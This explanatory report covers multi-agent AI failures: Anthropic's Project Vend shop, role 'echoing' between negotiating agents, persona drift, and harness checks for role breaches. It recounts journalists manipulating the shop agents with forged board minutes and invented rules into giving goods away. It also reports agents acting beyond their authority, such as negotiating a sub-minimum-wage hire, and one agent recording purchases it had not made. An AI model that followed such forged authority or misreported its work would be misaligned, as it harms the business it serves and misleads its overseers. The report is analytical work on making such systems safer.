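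Cash's refusals can explain only a little of the fall in discounts. Suppose Claudius used to give 100 discounts and now gives 20, all with approval. At eight approvals for each refusal, Cash would have refused two or three more. The other 77 or so disappeared for some other reason. Claudius may have proposed fewer discounts because each one needed approval, offered refunds and credits instead, or become better at pricing. This calculation assumes that the volume of trade stayed the same and that Cash approved discounts at the same rate as other lenient requests. If Cash was stricter about discounts, its refusals explain more of the fall.

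A high approval rate does not prove that Cash was a poor supervisor, because a human manager also approves most requests from an employee who knows which ones are worth making. Anthropic does not report how many of the approved requests were bad for the business, which one would need to know to judge Cash's decisions. The agents' conversations are better evidence. Petersson's co-founder told Latent Space that Cash began by strictly protecting margins. Claudius would then describe a customer in a difficult situation, Cash would agree to an exception, and after more discussion the two would hold much the same view.

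Claudius mostly respected the chain of command. In August 2025 Andon Labs described a deployment, probably this shop, with a chief executive and two agents running daily operations. Neither of the two agents had tried to overrule or sidestep the chief executive in months of work. The hierarchy failed mainly because the supervisor granted too much when its subordinate asked.

There were exceptions. After an employee reported thefts from the refrigerator, Claudius began negotiating to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. When someone else objected that it had no authority to hire people, Claudius replied that the chief executive would have to approve the hire anyway, a rule it had not applied when it started negotiating.

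A later incident shows the limits of giving instructions by message. By 2026 the agents could buy from Amazon themselves, and Cash told Claudius not to make a certain purchase because Cash would handle it. Claudius had already started the checkout and did not read the message until it had completed the purchase. Cash complained that this was the third time Claudius had ignored its instructions. Claudius had not disobeyed this one, and a more obedient model would have made the same purchase. Locking the checkout in the harness while Cash held the task would have prevented it.

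### Conversations that left the business behind

Cash and Claudius had a private channel, and nothing stopped them from using it all night. Anthropic reports that staff sometimes woke to find the two had been discussing "eternal transcendence" for hours. In one exchange, Cash celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes of work, $527 in revenue and an infinite pipeline across four continents. Claudius congratulated Cash, its chief executive, on the "ultimate final recognition" and replied with a list of its own achievements in the same style. Each agent mirrored and amplified the other's tone.

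In these exchanges the supervisor stopped holding the other agent to its targets and instead declared that both had surpassed them forever. Andon Labs found similar escalation, but in the form of alarm, in its chief executive agent. Customers were asking for refunds, which Andon Labs staff handled by hand, and the staff had not responded for a while. The agent wrote in capital letters about a "nuclear" payment crisis and filled its records with notes and tasks of almost no practical use. Andon Labs observed that in extreme cases such escalation makes agents use their tools less efficiently.

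Anthropic reports that more forceful prompting eventually stopped the night-time talk. Better prompts also reduced Claudius's unwise discounts, just as repeatedly rewriting the prompt made the Anthropic engineer's evaluator less lenient.

### Which procedures the software enforced

Anthropic counts "forcing Claudius to follow procedures" among its most effective changes. In the first phase, Claudius answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, it had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before replying. Prices became higher and waits longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic compares this to bureaucracy, in which checklists preserve what an organisation has learned from its mistakes.

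The word "forcing" suggests a structural control, but Anthropic imposed the procedure by prompting. It describes no software that held back a quotation until Claudius had done the research. The other measures divide as follows:

| Measure | How it worked | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Check price and delivery time before quoting | Instruction, with tools for the research | Higher prices, longer waits, both more realistic |
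| Get approval for financial decisions | Instruction | About eight approvals for each refusal |
| Keep margins at 50% or more | Instruction | No figure for compliance |
| Know what each item cost | Software always displayed the cost, but the model set the price | No separate figure |
| Collect payment before ordering | The model could create payment links | No separate figure |
| Leave purchases to a human | Anthropic withheld the payment interface | Claudius had to go through a human to buy anything |

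Only the last of these is a structural control. It limited what Claudius could spend, but not what it charged. Andon Labs had another structural control, human review of outgoing email. A customer claiming a $1 million budget asked an agent to find new language-processing algorithms, and the agent wrote an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asking about licences. A reviewer rejected it, so it was never sent. This control did not depend on the agent realising that a vending machine business has no use for a university's algorithms.

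An instruction about margins doesn't by itself prevent a sale at a loss. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, which describes the charts in Anthropic's report, the shop sold its branded hats at a loss of about 50%. Anthropic says it doesn't entirely know why. Cash's rule on margins may not have applied to merchandise, or may have come after the hats. Either way, nothing in the checkout system blocked the sale.

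Software could have enforced a minimum price easily, because the inventory system already held the cost of each item. If the margin is the profit as a share of the price, then

lowest permitted price = cost ÷ (1 − minimum margin)

and a 50% margin means charging at least twice the cost. A check of this kind would have stopped every sale below that price, however sad the customer's story. It would also have stopped Claudius from clearing out food that was about to expire. And it would not have touched refunds or store credits, which grew after Cash arrived, so those would have needed limits of their own.

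Project Vend is therefore mainly evidence about written instructions, and the results are mixed. The instruction to do research worked better than the instruction to seek approval. One likely reason is that research is a definite action that gives the agent facts, such as a supplier's price, that help it recognize a bad offer. Research also suits a helpful assistant, since customers benefit from realistic delivery dates. The approval rule relied on one agreeable model to refuse another's requests. Anthropic did not test the two instructions separately, so this is an interpretation.

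### A forged board meeting

In mid-November 2025 Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try the shop for three weeks. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine, described the trial in an article that To Vima republished. The trial began with the setup from the first phase, in which one agent, Claudius, ran on Sonnet 3.7. Claudius kept to its rules while only a few people could talk to it, but then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel.

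One of them, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and Claudius announced a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. But a colleague then cited an invented company rule and told Claudius to stop charging for goods, and it set every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt.

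After a week Anthropic switched to the newer setup, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius rejected requests for lower prices and special orders. Long came back with a forged document stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's employees. She also provided fake minutes of a meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended Cash's "approval authorities" and all for-profit sales. Claudius told Cash, which discussed the news with Claudius at some length and then accepted the board's decision, and everything became free again.

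Long's documents told the agents that the chief executive no longer had the power to refuse discounts, so she did not need to argue for any particular one. Other text could take that power away because it existed only as text in the agents' contexts. Something similar had happened at Anthropic during a vote on the chief executive's name. An employee's supporters convinced Claudius that he had won, and Anthropic reports that Claudius announced him as the actual chief executive. The people running the project had to give the post back to the agent.

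Software could have recorded who had approval authority and let only Andon Labs change that record. The forged minutes then could not have changed Cash's formal authority. But Cash might still have believed them and approved free goods itself, so protecting the supervisor's authority would not have been enough. A minimum price that neither agent could change would have prevented free goods in either case.

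Anthropic and Andon Labs gave a different explanation, that Claudius's context had filled with conversations and instructions until it lost track of its goals. Logan Graham of Anthropic also told Stern that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. Both may have contributed, but it is unclear from the trial how much. To find out, someone would have to give the same forged minutes to a freshly started pair of agents and see whether they refused.

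A newer agent did better in one respect. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists placed orders with Vendo, another Andon Labs agent. One journalist faked a letter on a hotel's letterhead to make a request look official, and Vendo rejected it. This is weaker evidence of progress than it seems, because models learn in training to refuse harmful requests. The journalists had been asking for things such as firearms and marijuana, and Petersson's comment on the refusal was about illegal goods. A letter asking for free snacks would have tested whether Vendo could protect a business. Vendo also lost track of several ordinary orders and recorded that it had obtained items it had not.

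### A supervisor built on the same model

Anthropic says Cash shared many of Claudius's deficiencies and blind spots, which makes sense because both ran on the same underlying model. A supervisor is useful when it catches mistakes its subordinate misses. If two agents have the same trained parameters, only their prompts and contexts can make them judge differently. A supervisor can be instructed to be strict, but the same trained habits that led its subordinate astray work against that instruction.

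A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose Claudius agrees to 20% of the bad deals that customers propose, and Cash, judging by itself, would approve 20% of them too. If their errors are independent, only 4% of bad deals get through, which makes Cash a very useful supervisor. If Cash approves exactly the same deals as Claudius, 20% get through and Cash adds nothing. In between, with p for each agent's error rate and ρ for the correlation between their errors,

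share of bad deals accepted = p² + ρp(1 − p)

and a correlation of 0.5 gives 12%. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured the correlation for the two agents.

Petersson suggested to Latent Space that the correlation might grow because the models remain helpful assistants "deep down", however strongly they are prompted to act otherwise. When the two talk for hours, their contexts fill with each other's messages, while information from customers and accounts, and the prompts that once kept their behaviour distinct, make up a shrinking share of the text. Both then drift towards the behaviour they were trained for. This would explain both the exceptions that Cash granted and the nights of mutual praise.

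In one episode that fits the argument especially well, an engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash called the idea brilliant and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Neither agent noticed that American law has banned such contracts since 1958 until a human employee told them. But a supervisor built on another model might easily have missed this too.

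There are other reasons to doubt that the shared model was the main problem. Cash learned about customers largely from Claudius, which presented their requests sympathetically. A supervisor on any model would have been at a disadvantage if it received only that side. Replacing Cash's model with a competitor's also might have changed little, since Andon Labs used six models from more than one developer and called all of its agents very sycophantic.

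Later experience counts against the strongest version of the argument, that two agents on one model must always fail together. Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space in 2026 that with the latest Sonnet model, Cash and Claudius had divided the work quite well. Cash ran new projects, such as a mystery box for customers, while Claudius handled daily requests. Claudius also quoted too low a price less often, so it needed less supervision. The founders presented this as an impression and gave no figures. If they are right, the improvement came from better defaults in both agents, which still shared one model.

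Clothius also did better than Cash, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear separation between Clothius's role and Claudius's. Clothius's job was easier for a helpful assistant because it mostly involved giving customers what they asked for. It had special design tools, which may have reinforced the separation, although Anthropic does not say whether Claudius lacked them.

The most direct test would change only the model that plays Cash and keep its prompt, the tools and the customers the same. A second version could let Cash see each customer's request and the item's cost before it reads Claudius's opinion. The first change should help more if Cash was too lenient because it runs on the same model as Claudius, and the second should help more if the cause was what Claudius told it.

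### What else changed in the shop

The two phases are hard to compare because almost everything changed. Claudius got newer models, a customer-tracking system, better web search and a view of its costs. Anthropic also opened shops in New York and London and added a second machine in San Francisco. It kept adjusting the design throughout and says there was no clean break between the phases.

Discounts may also have fallen partly because employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals and fewer of them asked. The newspaper trial is useful here because it brought in people who had not yet lost interest. The newer setup failed there too, although it worked for a while.

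The timing does little to support the idea that a chief executive made the shop profitable. By late August 2025, Andon Labs had run its hierarchy for months but reported that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit. The Decoder describes a chart of weekly results in which steady profits begin only in October. Better tools, revised prompts or a newer model could each explain this delay more easily than Cash's arrival.

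### Up to eighty agents and a fantasy game

Anthropic's later experiment, described in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), changed the instructions and the model separately, which Anthropic never did with the shop. Teams of 10 to 80 agents each worked for 12 hours to build a fantasy game, played as text in a web browser. Every agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and shared a discussion forum and a code repository with the others. Anthropic tried five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

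It also tried three prompts. The first told the agents to form teams and work together. The second specified which teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

The prompts made little difference. All three led to bad games, with confusing interfaces and a pace that did not suit human players. How the agents worked together depended far more on the model, and Anthropic measured this in two ways. One was the share of pull requests that the team merged. A pull request is a proposed change to the shared code, and it becomes part of the main version only when someone merges it. The other was code sharing, which measures how far agents worked on the same files. For one agent, if wᵢ is the proportion of file i that the agent wrote,

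code sharing = Σ wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) ÷ Σ wᵢ

An agent that wrote all of its files alone scores 0. One that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.18, and one that wrote 10% of each of many files scores 0.9.

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did worst. Their agents worked on the same files but often made conflicting changes, which they then abandoned. The share of changes they merged fell steeply as the teams grew. With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 team opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 team opened 980, and both closed only a few. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes because their agents hardly worked together. The typical agent kept its files to itself, so there were few conflicts. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and a relatively high degree of file sharing.

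These patterns look like trained defaults, because Anthropic's description of the prompts includes no instruction for Opus 4.8 to avoid other agents' files or for Sonnet 5 to share them. Skill could also explain some of the difference, since a newer model may be better at resolving conflicting versions of a file.

The finding about the prompts is less secure. Anthropic averaged both measures over the three prompts and gives no separate figures for the teams with a chief executive. Because all the games were poor, any advantage from a particular prompt would have been hard to detect. Anthropic also does not report whether the agents took their assignments from the chief executive. The instruction was weak if the agents ignored the chief executive, but if they obeyed and the results were no better, the hierarchy itself did not help, and a developer would gain little by enforcing it.

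Anthropic did not test a hierarchy that the software enforced. The company could have set the repository to reject any change that the chief executive had not assigned, or given the chief executive alone the power to merge. Either rule might have prevented many of the conflicts, but it could also have created a queue. If the Opus 4.6 team had still opened 980 pull requests in 12 hours, its chief executive would have had to handle one every 44 seconds.

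## Agents that take over the role of their conversation partner

Cash and Claudius ended up praising each other in the same voice, but both ran on the same model, so it is unclear from the shop how much of this came from the conversation itself. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce studied conversations between agents with competing interests, which often ran on models from different companies. They found that an agent sometimes drops its own role and mirrors the agent it is talking to. For example, a customer's agent begins to speak as if it worked for the hotel.

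### Customers and sellers

In three of the study's four domains, a buyer agent dealt with a seller agent over hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies. The fourth domain paired a patient with a doctor. The researchers combined 22 customer set-ups, which differed in model and reasoning effort, with three seller set-ups, giving 66 configurations and more than 2,500 conversations. Each agent could see the other's messages but not its instructions, tools or reasoning.

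Each prompt contained a role, instructions and a secret scoring system. The customer agent's goal was to book one night in a room with a king-size bed for at most $150. It gained a point for every dollar below that price and lost one for every dollar above it. Breakfast and late checkout earned it three points each. The hotel agent earned points mainly for revenue.

In one conversation, the customer agent ran on Gemini-2.5-Flash and the hotel agent on GPT-4o. The hotel agent offered to add late checkout to Room 103 for $20, which brought the price to $160, and asked whether the customer wanted to book. The customer agent replied as if it were the hotel, instead of accepting, refusing or haggling as a customer normally would. It said it had "saved that offer for you", listed what the hotel agent would be getting, and asked if there was anything else it could assist with. The hotel agent then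 confirmed the booking.

If the scoring in the published prompt applied to this run, the booking was bad for the customer. A price of $140 without late checkout was worth ten points. Paying $20 more lowered the score by 20 points and late checkout raised it by three, so the customer ended up 17 points worse off. The run still counted as a success because the agents completed a transaction, as they did in about 93% of all runs.

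An agent that loses its role can still get a better deal. In one negotiation, a car dealer's agent offered a Toyota for $35,500, or $36,000 with a backup camera. The customer's agent replied as if it were the dealer, offering to include the camera for a total of $35,000. The dealer's agent agreed, which saved the customer $1,000 on the car with the camera.

### How the researchers detected echoing

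GPT-4o judged each completed conversation using a description of both roles and a list of warning signs, such as a customer who writes "We look forward to welcoming you". It reported whether either agent had spoken out of role, which one, and in which message this first happened. Human reviewers labelled 150 of the conversations and agreed with GPT-4o on 91% of them.

The reviewers used the same definition and warning signs as the judge, so their agreement shows that the judge applied the definition consistently, but not that every flagged agent had taken over its partner's role. The customer agent in Room 103, for example, was working for a human and had a tool for storing offers. When it wrote that it had saved the offer "for you", it may have mistaken the hotel for its own client and been reporting what it had done. That would still be a failure, but the agent would not have taken over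 the hotel's role.

The rates also depend on which model judges the conversations. GPT-4o detected echoing in 28% of the conversations in a shared sample, while three other models detected it in 38% to 46%. The comparisons between customer models are therefore more reliable than the absolute figures.

### Which agents echoed, and when

Gemini-2.5-Flash echoed most often, in 64% to 73% of conversations depending on the domain. GPT-4o ranged from 17% in supply purchasing to 58% in car sales, and GPT-5 from 2% to 10%. The small Llama-3.1-8B averaged 11.5%, well below several much larger models.

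Models that reasoned before each reply echoed in 32.8% of conversations, only a little less than the 37.7% for models that did not. More reasoning effort made no difference, with rates of 32.7%, 32.8% and 32.9% at low, medium and high effort. When Shekkizhar and colleagues read the models' reasoning, they rarely found a model checking whether its reply suited its role. One customer agent planned to provide details "back to the user", although it could write only to the hotel.

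Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that the role prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. But the stage of the deal could also explain the timing. Conversations with echoing lasted 9.6 turns on average, so turn seven or eight usually fell near the close of the deal, when sellers send confirmations and thanks. In another hotel conversation, the customer agent repeated the hotel's confirmation almost word for word after the booking was complete, addressing it to "Mr. Smith", the name it had given as its own. An experiment could separate the effects of conversation length and deal stage by having some agents close a deal at turn three and others chat for fifteen turns before closing one.

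In the medical domain, most models did not echo. Shekkizhar and colleagues think the doctor's clear authority keeps the agents in their roles. However, Llama-3.1-8B echoed in 30% of these conversations, more often than when it was buying things. One patient agent, running on Gemini-2.5-Flash, called its own diabetes "your diabetes" while discussing its blood sugar with the doctor.

### Stronger prompts and a failed reminder

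The researchers tried three versions of the role prompt. The shortest only named the role. The next told the customer agent to act as someone who needs a room and is looking for good value. The strongest added that the agent represented only the customer's interests and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue. The stronger versions reduced echoing modestly in some models, but Gemini-2.5-Flash's echoing rate stayed above 60% with every version.

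Even the strongest version did not forbid the agent from speaking for the hotel. It also described the agent as booking "for yourself", which contradicted the instructions below it to book on behalf of a human. The experiment shows that telling an agent whose side it is on does not reliably prevent echoing. A plain ban on confirming bookings or welcoming guests might have worked better, but the study did not test one.

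Repeating the role during the conversation went badly. Every few turns, the harness added the role prompt to the agent's own last message, under the heading "Internal reassertion of my identity instruction". The agents treated this text as part of their own writing style and began to produce the heading themselves. One customer agent told the hotel that its reservation was confirmed, offered further help, and then wrote the heading, followed by "You are a customer agent."

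### A required field for the role

A different kind of reminder worked much better. The harness required each reply to have two fields, one called "role" and one called "message". At every turn:

1. The model fills in the role field with a short description of who it is.
2. It writes the message, with that description directly before it in the context.
3. The harness separates the two fields and sends the other agent only the message.

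With this format, echoing fell to 9% across 24 configurations of GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The 70% rate for Gemini-2.5-Flash is not the baseline for this drop. The researchers left out the Gemini models because they had trouble combining tools with structured replies. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 had low rates to begin with, so most of the drop must have come from other models, such as GPT-4o.

Although the harness imposes the format, it is best classed as a written reminder rather than a structural control. The harness ensures that each message has a role field, but it does not check what the model writes there or whether the message fits the role. An agent could write "customer agent" in the first field and then, in the second, write the greeting that the hotel's agent should give. The format makes the model write itself a reminder before each message, but the model still has to act on it, so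 the remaining 9% is what one would expect.

An experiment could test this by changing one part of the format at a time. One version would fill the first field with something irrelevant, such as the date. If echoing fell just as much, the benefit would come from structured writing, not from the role. In a second version, the harness would insert the role sentence before each reply and let the model answer in ordinary text. If that worked equally well, a well-placed reminder would be enough. A third version would put the role field after the message and delete it before the next turn. This should have little effect, because the field would come too late to remind the model of its role.

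The version of the reminder with irrelevant content matters most, because reminders can work for reasons unrelated to their meaning. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu et al., 2026) studied long programming sessions and tried to restore models' usual behaviour with a short exchange that reminded the model it was an AI assistant without preferences and gave an example of a correctly formatted answer. This raised compliance on new formatting tasks by about eight percentage points, but a placebo exchange with the same structure and no mention of identity raised it by about as much.

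### Telling an agent which messages are its own

Some echoing may come from how the harness presents the conversation. Each message a chat model reads is normally labelled "user" or "assistant", and the model writes the assistant's messages. If two agents read the same labelled transcript, one agent's own messages appear under "user" and its partner's under "assistant", which can lead that agent to continue in its partner's role.

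In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) tested this on conversations between a client agent seeking advice and an agent that responded. They stored each message with its speaker's name, and code prepared a separate transcript for each agent, labelling its own messages "self" and the other's "partner". The role prompts and models stayed the same. With ordinary labels, human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on which of GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus played each part. With the new labels, they found none in any of the nine pairings. An automatic judge still flagged 3% to 24% of conversations, but the annotators disagreed with it in every case.

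Confused labels probably do not explain the Salesforce results, since that harness kept a separate history for each agent and seems to have labelled the agent's own messages "assistant". But those labels put the hotel in the position of the user, whom a chat model has learned to help. Luo and Laban's labels also remove that cue. Code does the relabelling, which gives the model a clearer view of the conversation but does not limit what the agent can write, so a client agent could still start giving advice.

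### What a drifting agent moves towards

An agent that leaves its role might return to its trained default, adopt its partner's role, or simply continue in the style of the latest text. A hotel conversation hardly distinguishes these, because the partner is a helpful service agent and so is the default assistant. Other conversations would:

| Situation | Drift to the trained default | Drift to the partner's role | Drift to the latest text |
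|---|---|---|---|
| A seller talks to a customer | Keeps serving the customer | Begins to buy | Repeats the customer's phrases |
| A customer talks to another customer | Offers help | Remains a customer | Repeats the other customer's phrases |
| A drifting customer receives a neutral message | Still offers help | Still speaks as the seller | Stops sounding like the seller |

Shekkizhar and colleagues found that customer agents echoed their partners, or took over their role, more than seller agents did. This supports the explanation that agents fall back on the role they were trained for, since the researchers point out that models learn mostly to provide service and seldom to receive it. However, the seller agents used only three set-ups, chosen partly because they echoed little, while the customer agents included Gemini-2.5-Flash. A fair comparison would test every model in both roles.

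The transcripts suggest more than one explanation. The customer agent that repeated "Mr. Smith" followed the latest text closely. Another customer, OpenAI's o3 at high reasoning effort, tried to buy battery cells from a supplier whose catalogue had no details of them, then wrote its own sales proposal for 100,000 cells at $3.20 each with delivery in 25 days. The supplier had no offer for it to copy, so the customer must have taken on the job of selling, whether from its training or from its partner's role.

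Research on the assistant persona seems at first to show the reverse, with models leaving the helpful assistant behind. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded the internal activity of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, as they played 275 characters. The characters differed most along a single direction. The ordinary assistant lay near one end, close to roles such as reviewer and consultant, while ghosts and bards lay near the other. The researchers defined the axis as

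assistant axis = average activity as the default assistant − average activity when playing other roles

They then followed conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with programming or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own consciousness.

These models started as the default assistant, while the Salesforce customers started in an assigned role, so both sets of results can be right. The latest message may have influenced the models in both. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. They concluded that the latest message matters more than the model's earlier position.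 In one case, Qwen played a broker of illegal stock tips and drifted back towards the default assistant after a series of ordinary how-to questions. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs.

A hotel agent's messages are full of prices, room details and offers of help, much like an ordinary service chat. They may lead a customer agent to act like an assistant, as the how-to questions did with the broker. If so, the latest message determines when an agent drifts, and training makes the service role the easiest one to drift into. That fits both the persona selection account and a simpler habit of replying helpfully to any message.

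The agent's own earlier messages probably matter too. A customer agent that has once answered as the hotel has that answer in its context for the rest of the conversation. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a small social network of 50 agents, each with a written personality and its own notes. Swapping either the personalities or the notes between pairs of agents moved each agent's behaviour about 60% of the way towards the other's, and the notes had a slightly larger effect. The two effects overlap, presumably because an agent's notes reflect its personality. Still, an agent's record of what it has done seems to affect its behaviour about as much as its written personality does.

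Lu and colleagues also built a tool that could help to test these explanations. Their method, activation capping, changes the model's internal activity whenever it falls too far from the assistant end:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activity in one layer of the model, v is the assistant axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along that axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. The formula leaves positions above τ unchanged and raises those below it to τ. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used a persona to get around the model's safeguards, with no loss on tests of ability. It is a structural control, but it holds the model to its default role rather than its assigned one. If customer agents that echo are drifting towards the assistant, capping should not reduce echoing and may increase it. If their partner is drawing them away from the assistant, capping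 should reduce echoing. The Llama models would suit a test of this, since they are open and some of them echo.

### Newer models

Neither echoing study covers a frontier model released in 2026. *ContextEcho* does, but it measures whether a long programming session changes the tone in which a model answers unrelated questions, rather than echoing. Asked for its favourite programming language, a model in a fresh chat may reply that it has no preferences, while after hours of work it names Python. Ding, Yu and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 3 for how much they sounded like the usual assistant, and compared each real session with meaningless filler of the same length.

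In the main comparison, 17 of 23 models shifted by at least 0.3 points. The shift was present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way into a session, and did not grow afterwards. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had similar effects. These results are evidence against the idea that the shift happens because the original instructions slowly fade, at least for tone. They do not fit easily with earlier work by Li and colleagues, cited by Lu and colleagues, in which models paid less attention to an assigned persona within a few turns. The results may differ because assigned roles fade in a way that trained roles do not.

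When Ding, Yu and colleagues added newer models in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, GPT-6 hardly at all, and Claude Fable 5.1 by an amount in between. The size of these shifts is uncertain because judges in an earlier part of the study disagreed even about whether the average shift was positive or negative. Questions about identity produced much the same answers before and after a session, so Opus 5 may become more willing to name a favourite language without becoming more likely to speak for the hotel.

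## Checking each message against the sender's role

When a customer agent sends a message that speaks for the hotel, the harness handles that message before the other agent reads it. A developer could add a check at that point to compare the message with the sender's role and correct it. How much this would help depends on how often agents leave their roles and how much harm results.

### How often a broken role causes a failure

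In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,642 traces (records of complete runs) from seven multi-agent systems. Experts read 150 traces closely and identified 14 kinds of failure, and a language model then labelled the larger set. The resulting taxonomy, MAST, covers flaws in system design, poor coordination between agents and weak checking of results.

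Disobeying a role made up 1.5% of the failures, while needless repetition of steps made up 15.7%. One example of disobedience comes from ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company. Its chief product officer sometimes closed a discussion without the chief executive, who was supposed to have the last word.

The low figure is partly due to how MAST divides failures. Ending a run too early and checking a result badly have their own categories, although an agent that does either may also be neglecting its role. A breach that did no visible harm might not count as a failure.

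Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two of the systems, once with better prompts and once with a new arrangement of agents. They rewrote ChatDev's prompts to let only the more senior agent end a discussion and to instruct the checking agents to look for unusual cases. The new arrangement turned ChatDev's one-way sequence of steps into a loop, which ended when the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the program addressed all the reviewers' points, or after a maximum number of rounds.

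The other system, AG2, used two agents to solve maths problems. Its new prompt added instructions for checking the answer, and its new arrangement divided the work among a solver, a programmer and a verifier.

| System and task | Original | Better prompts | New arrangement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatDev, 32 small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval (short programming exercises) | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
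| AG2 with GPT-4, maths | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, maths | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |

On the small programs, the scores correspond to 8, 11 and 13 successes, so the loop succeeded on only two more programs than the better prompts. In maths, the prompts did at least as well as the new arrangement. The loop was also only partly a structural control, because code sent the work round again but a model decided when it was good enough.

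Roles may matter even less when all the agents do the same job. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines debates in which several agents answer the same question and revise their answers after reading each other's. It compares set-ups that differ in only one respect, using the same questions for each. Explicit roles had no detectable effect on failures. A hierarchy made the group waver less between answers but did not make it fail less often. Letting the agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%.

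Checking messages against roles is more useful when agents divide the work and one agent's message becomes another's instructions. For example, if a verifier oversteps its role by issuing a plan, three other agents may carry it out.

### Turning a role into a score

Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, describe a check for systems of this kind. Their method, Agent Trajectory Control, treats each role as a contract and handles every message in five steps:

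1. An encoder turns the message and its context into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the message does.
2. The harness scores the vector and the text for role drift.
3. It computes a target, which is a nearby vector that fits the role better.
4. A language model rewrites the message to match the target and the contract.
5. The harness encodes and scores the new version, which then enters the shared conversation.

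The encoder is a small language model that gives texts with similar content similar vectors. For each role, Maliha and colleagues build 16 vectors from the role's description and from examples of an agent performing it properly. The role's space consists of all combinations of these vectors. A typical verifier message should fall mostly inside the verifier's space.

The drift score has four parts. The first measures how much of the message lies outside the sender's own role, and the second measures how much lies inside the combined space of all the other roles. The third covers speech acts, which are the functions a message performs, such as asserting, delegating or summarising. A classifier estimates the probability that the message performs each one, and the score adds up the estimates for those the role does not allow. The fourth part counts breaches of the contract, meaning forbidden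 acts the message contains and required acts it lacks.

In symbols:

D_out = ‖(I − P)z‖²

D_leak = ‖Qz‖²

D_ling = Σ (1 − bₖ)ℓₖ

D_logic = forbidden acts present + required acts missing

Here z is the message's vector, which always has length 1. P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the sender's role space, I leaves a vector unchanged, and Q keeps only the part that lies in the other roles' space. For each speech act k, ℓₖ is the classifier's confidence between 0 and 1, and bₖ is 1 if the role allows the act and 0 if it does not. The total, which Maliha and colleagues call role-drift energy, is a weighted sum:

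E = αD_out + βD_leak + γD_ling + δD_logic

They set the weights α, β, γ and δ to 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.75. In a pilot study, they labelled messages from two existing benchmarks as stable or drifted and averaged each part of the score. The average stable message had

E = 0.18 + 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.07 + 0.75 × 0.05 ≈ 0.36

and the average drifted message had

E = 0.57 + 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.31 ≈ 1.47

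The contract catches surprisingly little drift. D_logic counts breaches, so it is a whole number for any single message. If it averages 0.31 over the drifted messages, at most 31% of them broke any clause, and the list of forbidden and required acts missed the other 69% or more. By the same reasoning, at most 5% of stable messages raised false alarms. An explicit list of acts therefore seems to be precise but to miss most drift, which may be why Maliha and colleagues add the vectors.

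### Rewriting the message

To find the target, the harness looks within the sender's role space for the vector z′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖z′ − z‖² + λ‖Qz′‖²

The first term keeps the target close to what the agent wrote. The second term pushes the target away from the other roles. λ controls the strength of that push, and Maliha and colleagues set it to 0.5.

Suppose a system has only two roles, verifying and planning, each represented by a single direction at right angles to the other. A verifier's message has the vector (0.6, 0.8), with verifying as the first component and planning as the second. D_out and D_leak are then both 0.8² = 0.64. The target is (0.6, 0), which keeps the verifying component and removes the planning one. Real roles overlap, since planners and verifiers both reason about evidence. The penalty therefore also reduces the parts of the verifier's role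 that it shares with the planner, and a large λ removes content that the verifier's role allows.

In one of the paper's examples, an executor, which carries out decisions, announced that it would mark a request as approved in the system's shared memory. In the rewritten message, it waits for one agent to update the memory and for another to confirm the approval. In another example, a memory-writer, which stores information, wrote "The user should choose option B because it is cheaper." The rewritten message records that option B costs the least of the available choices.

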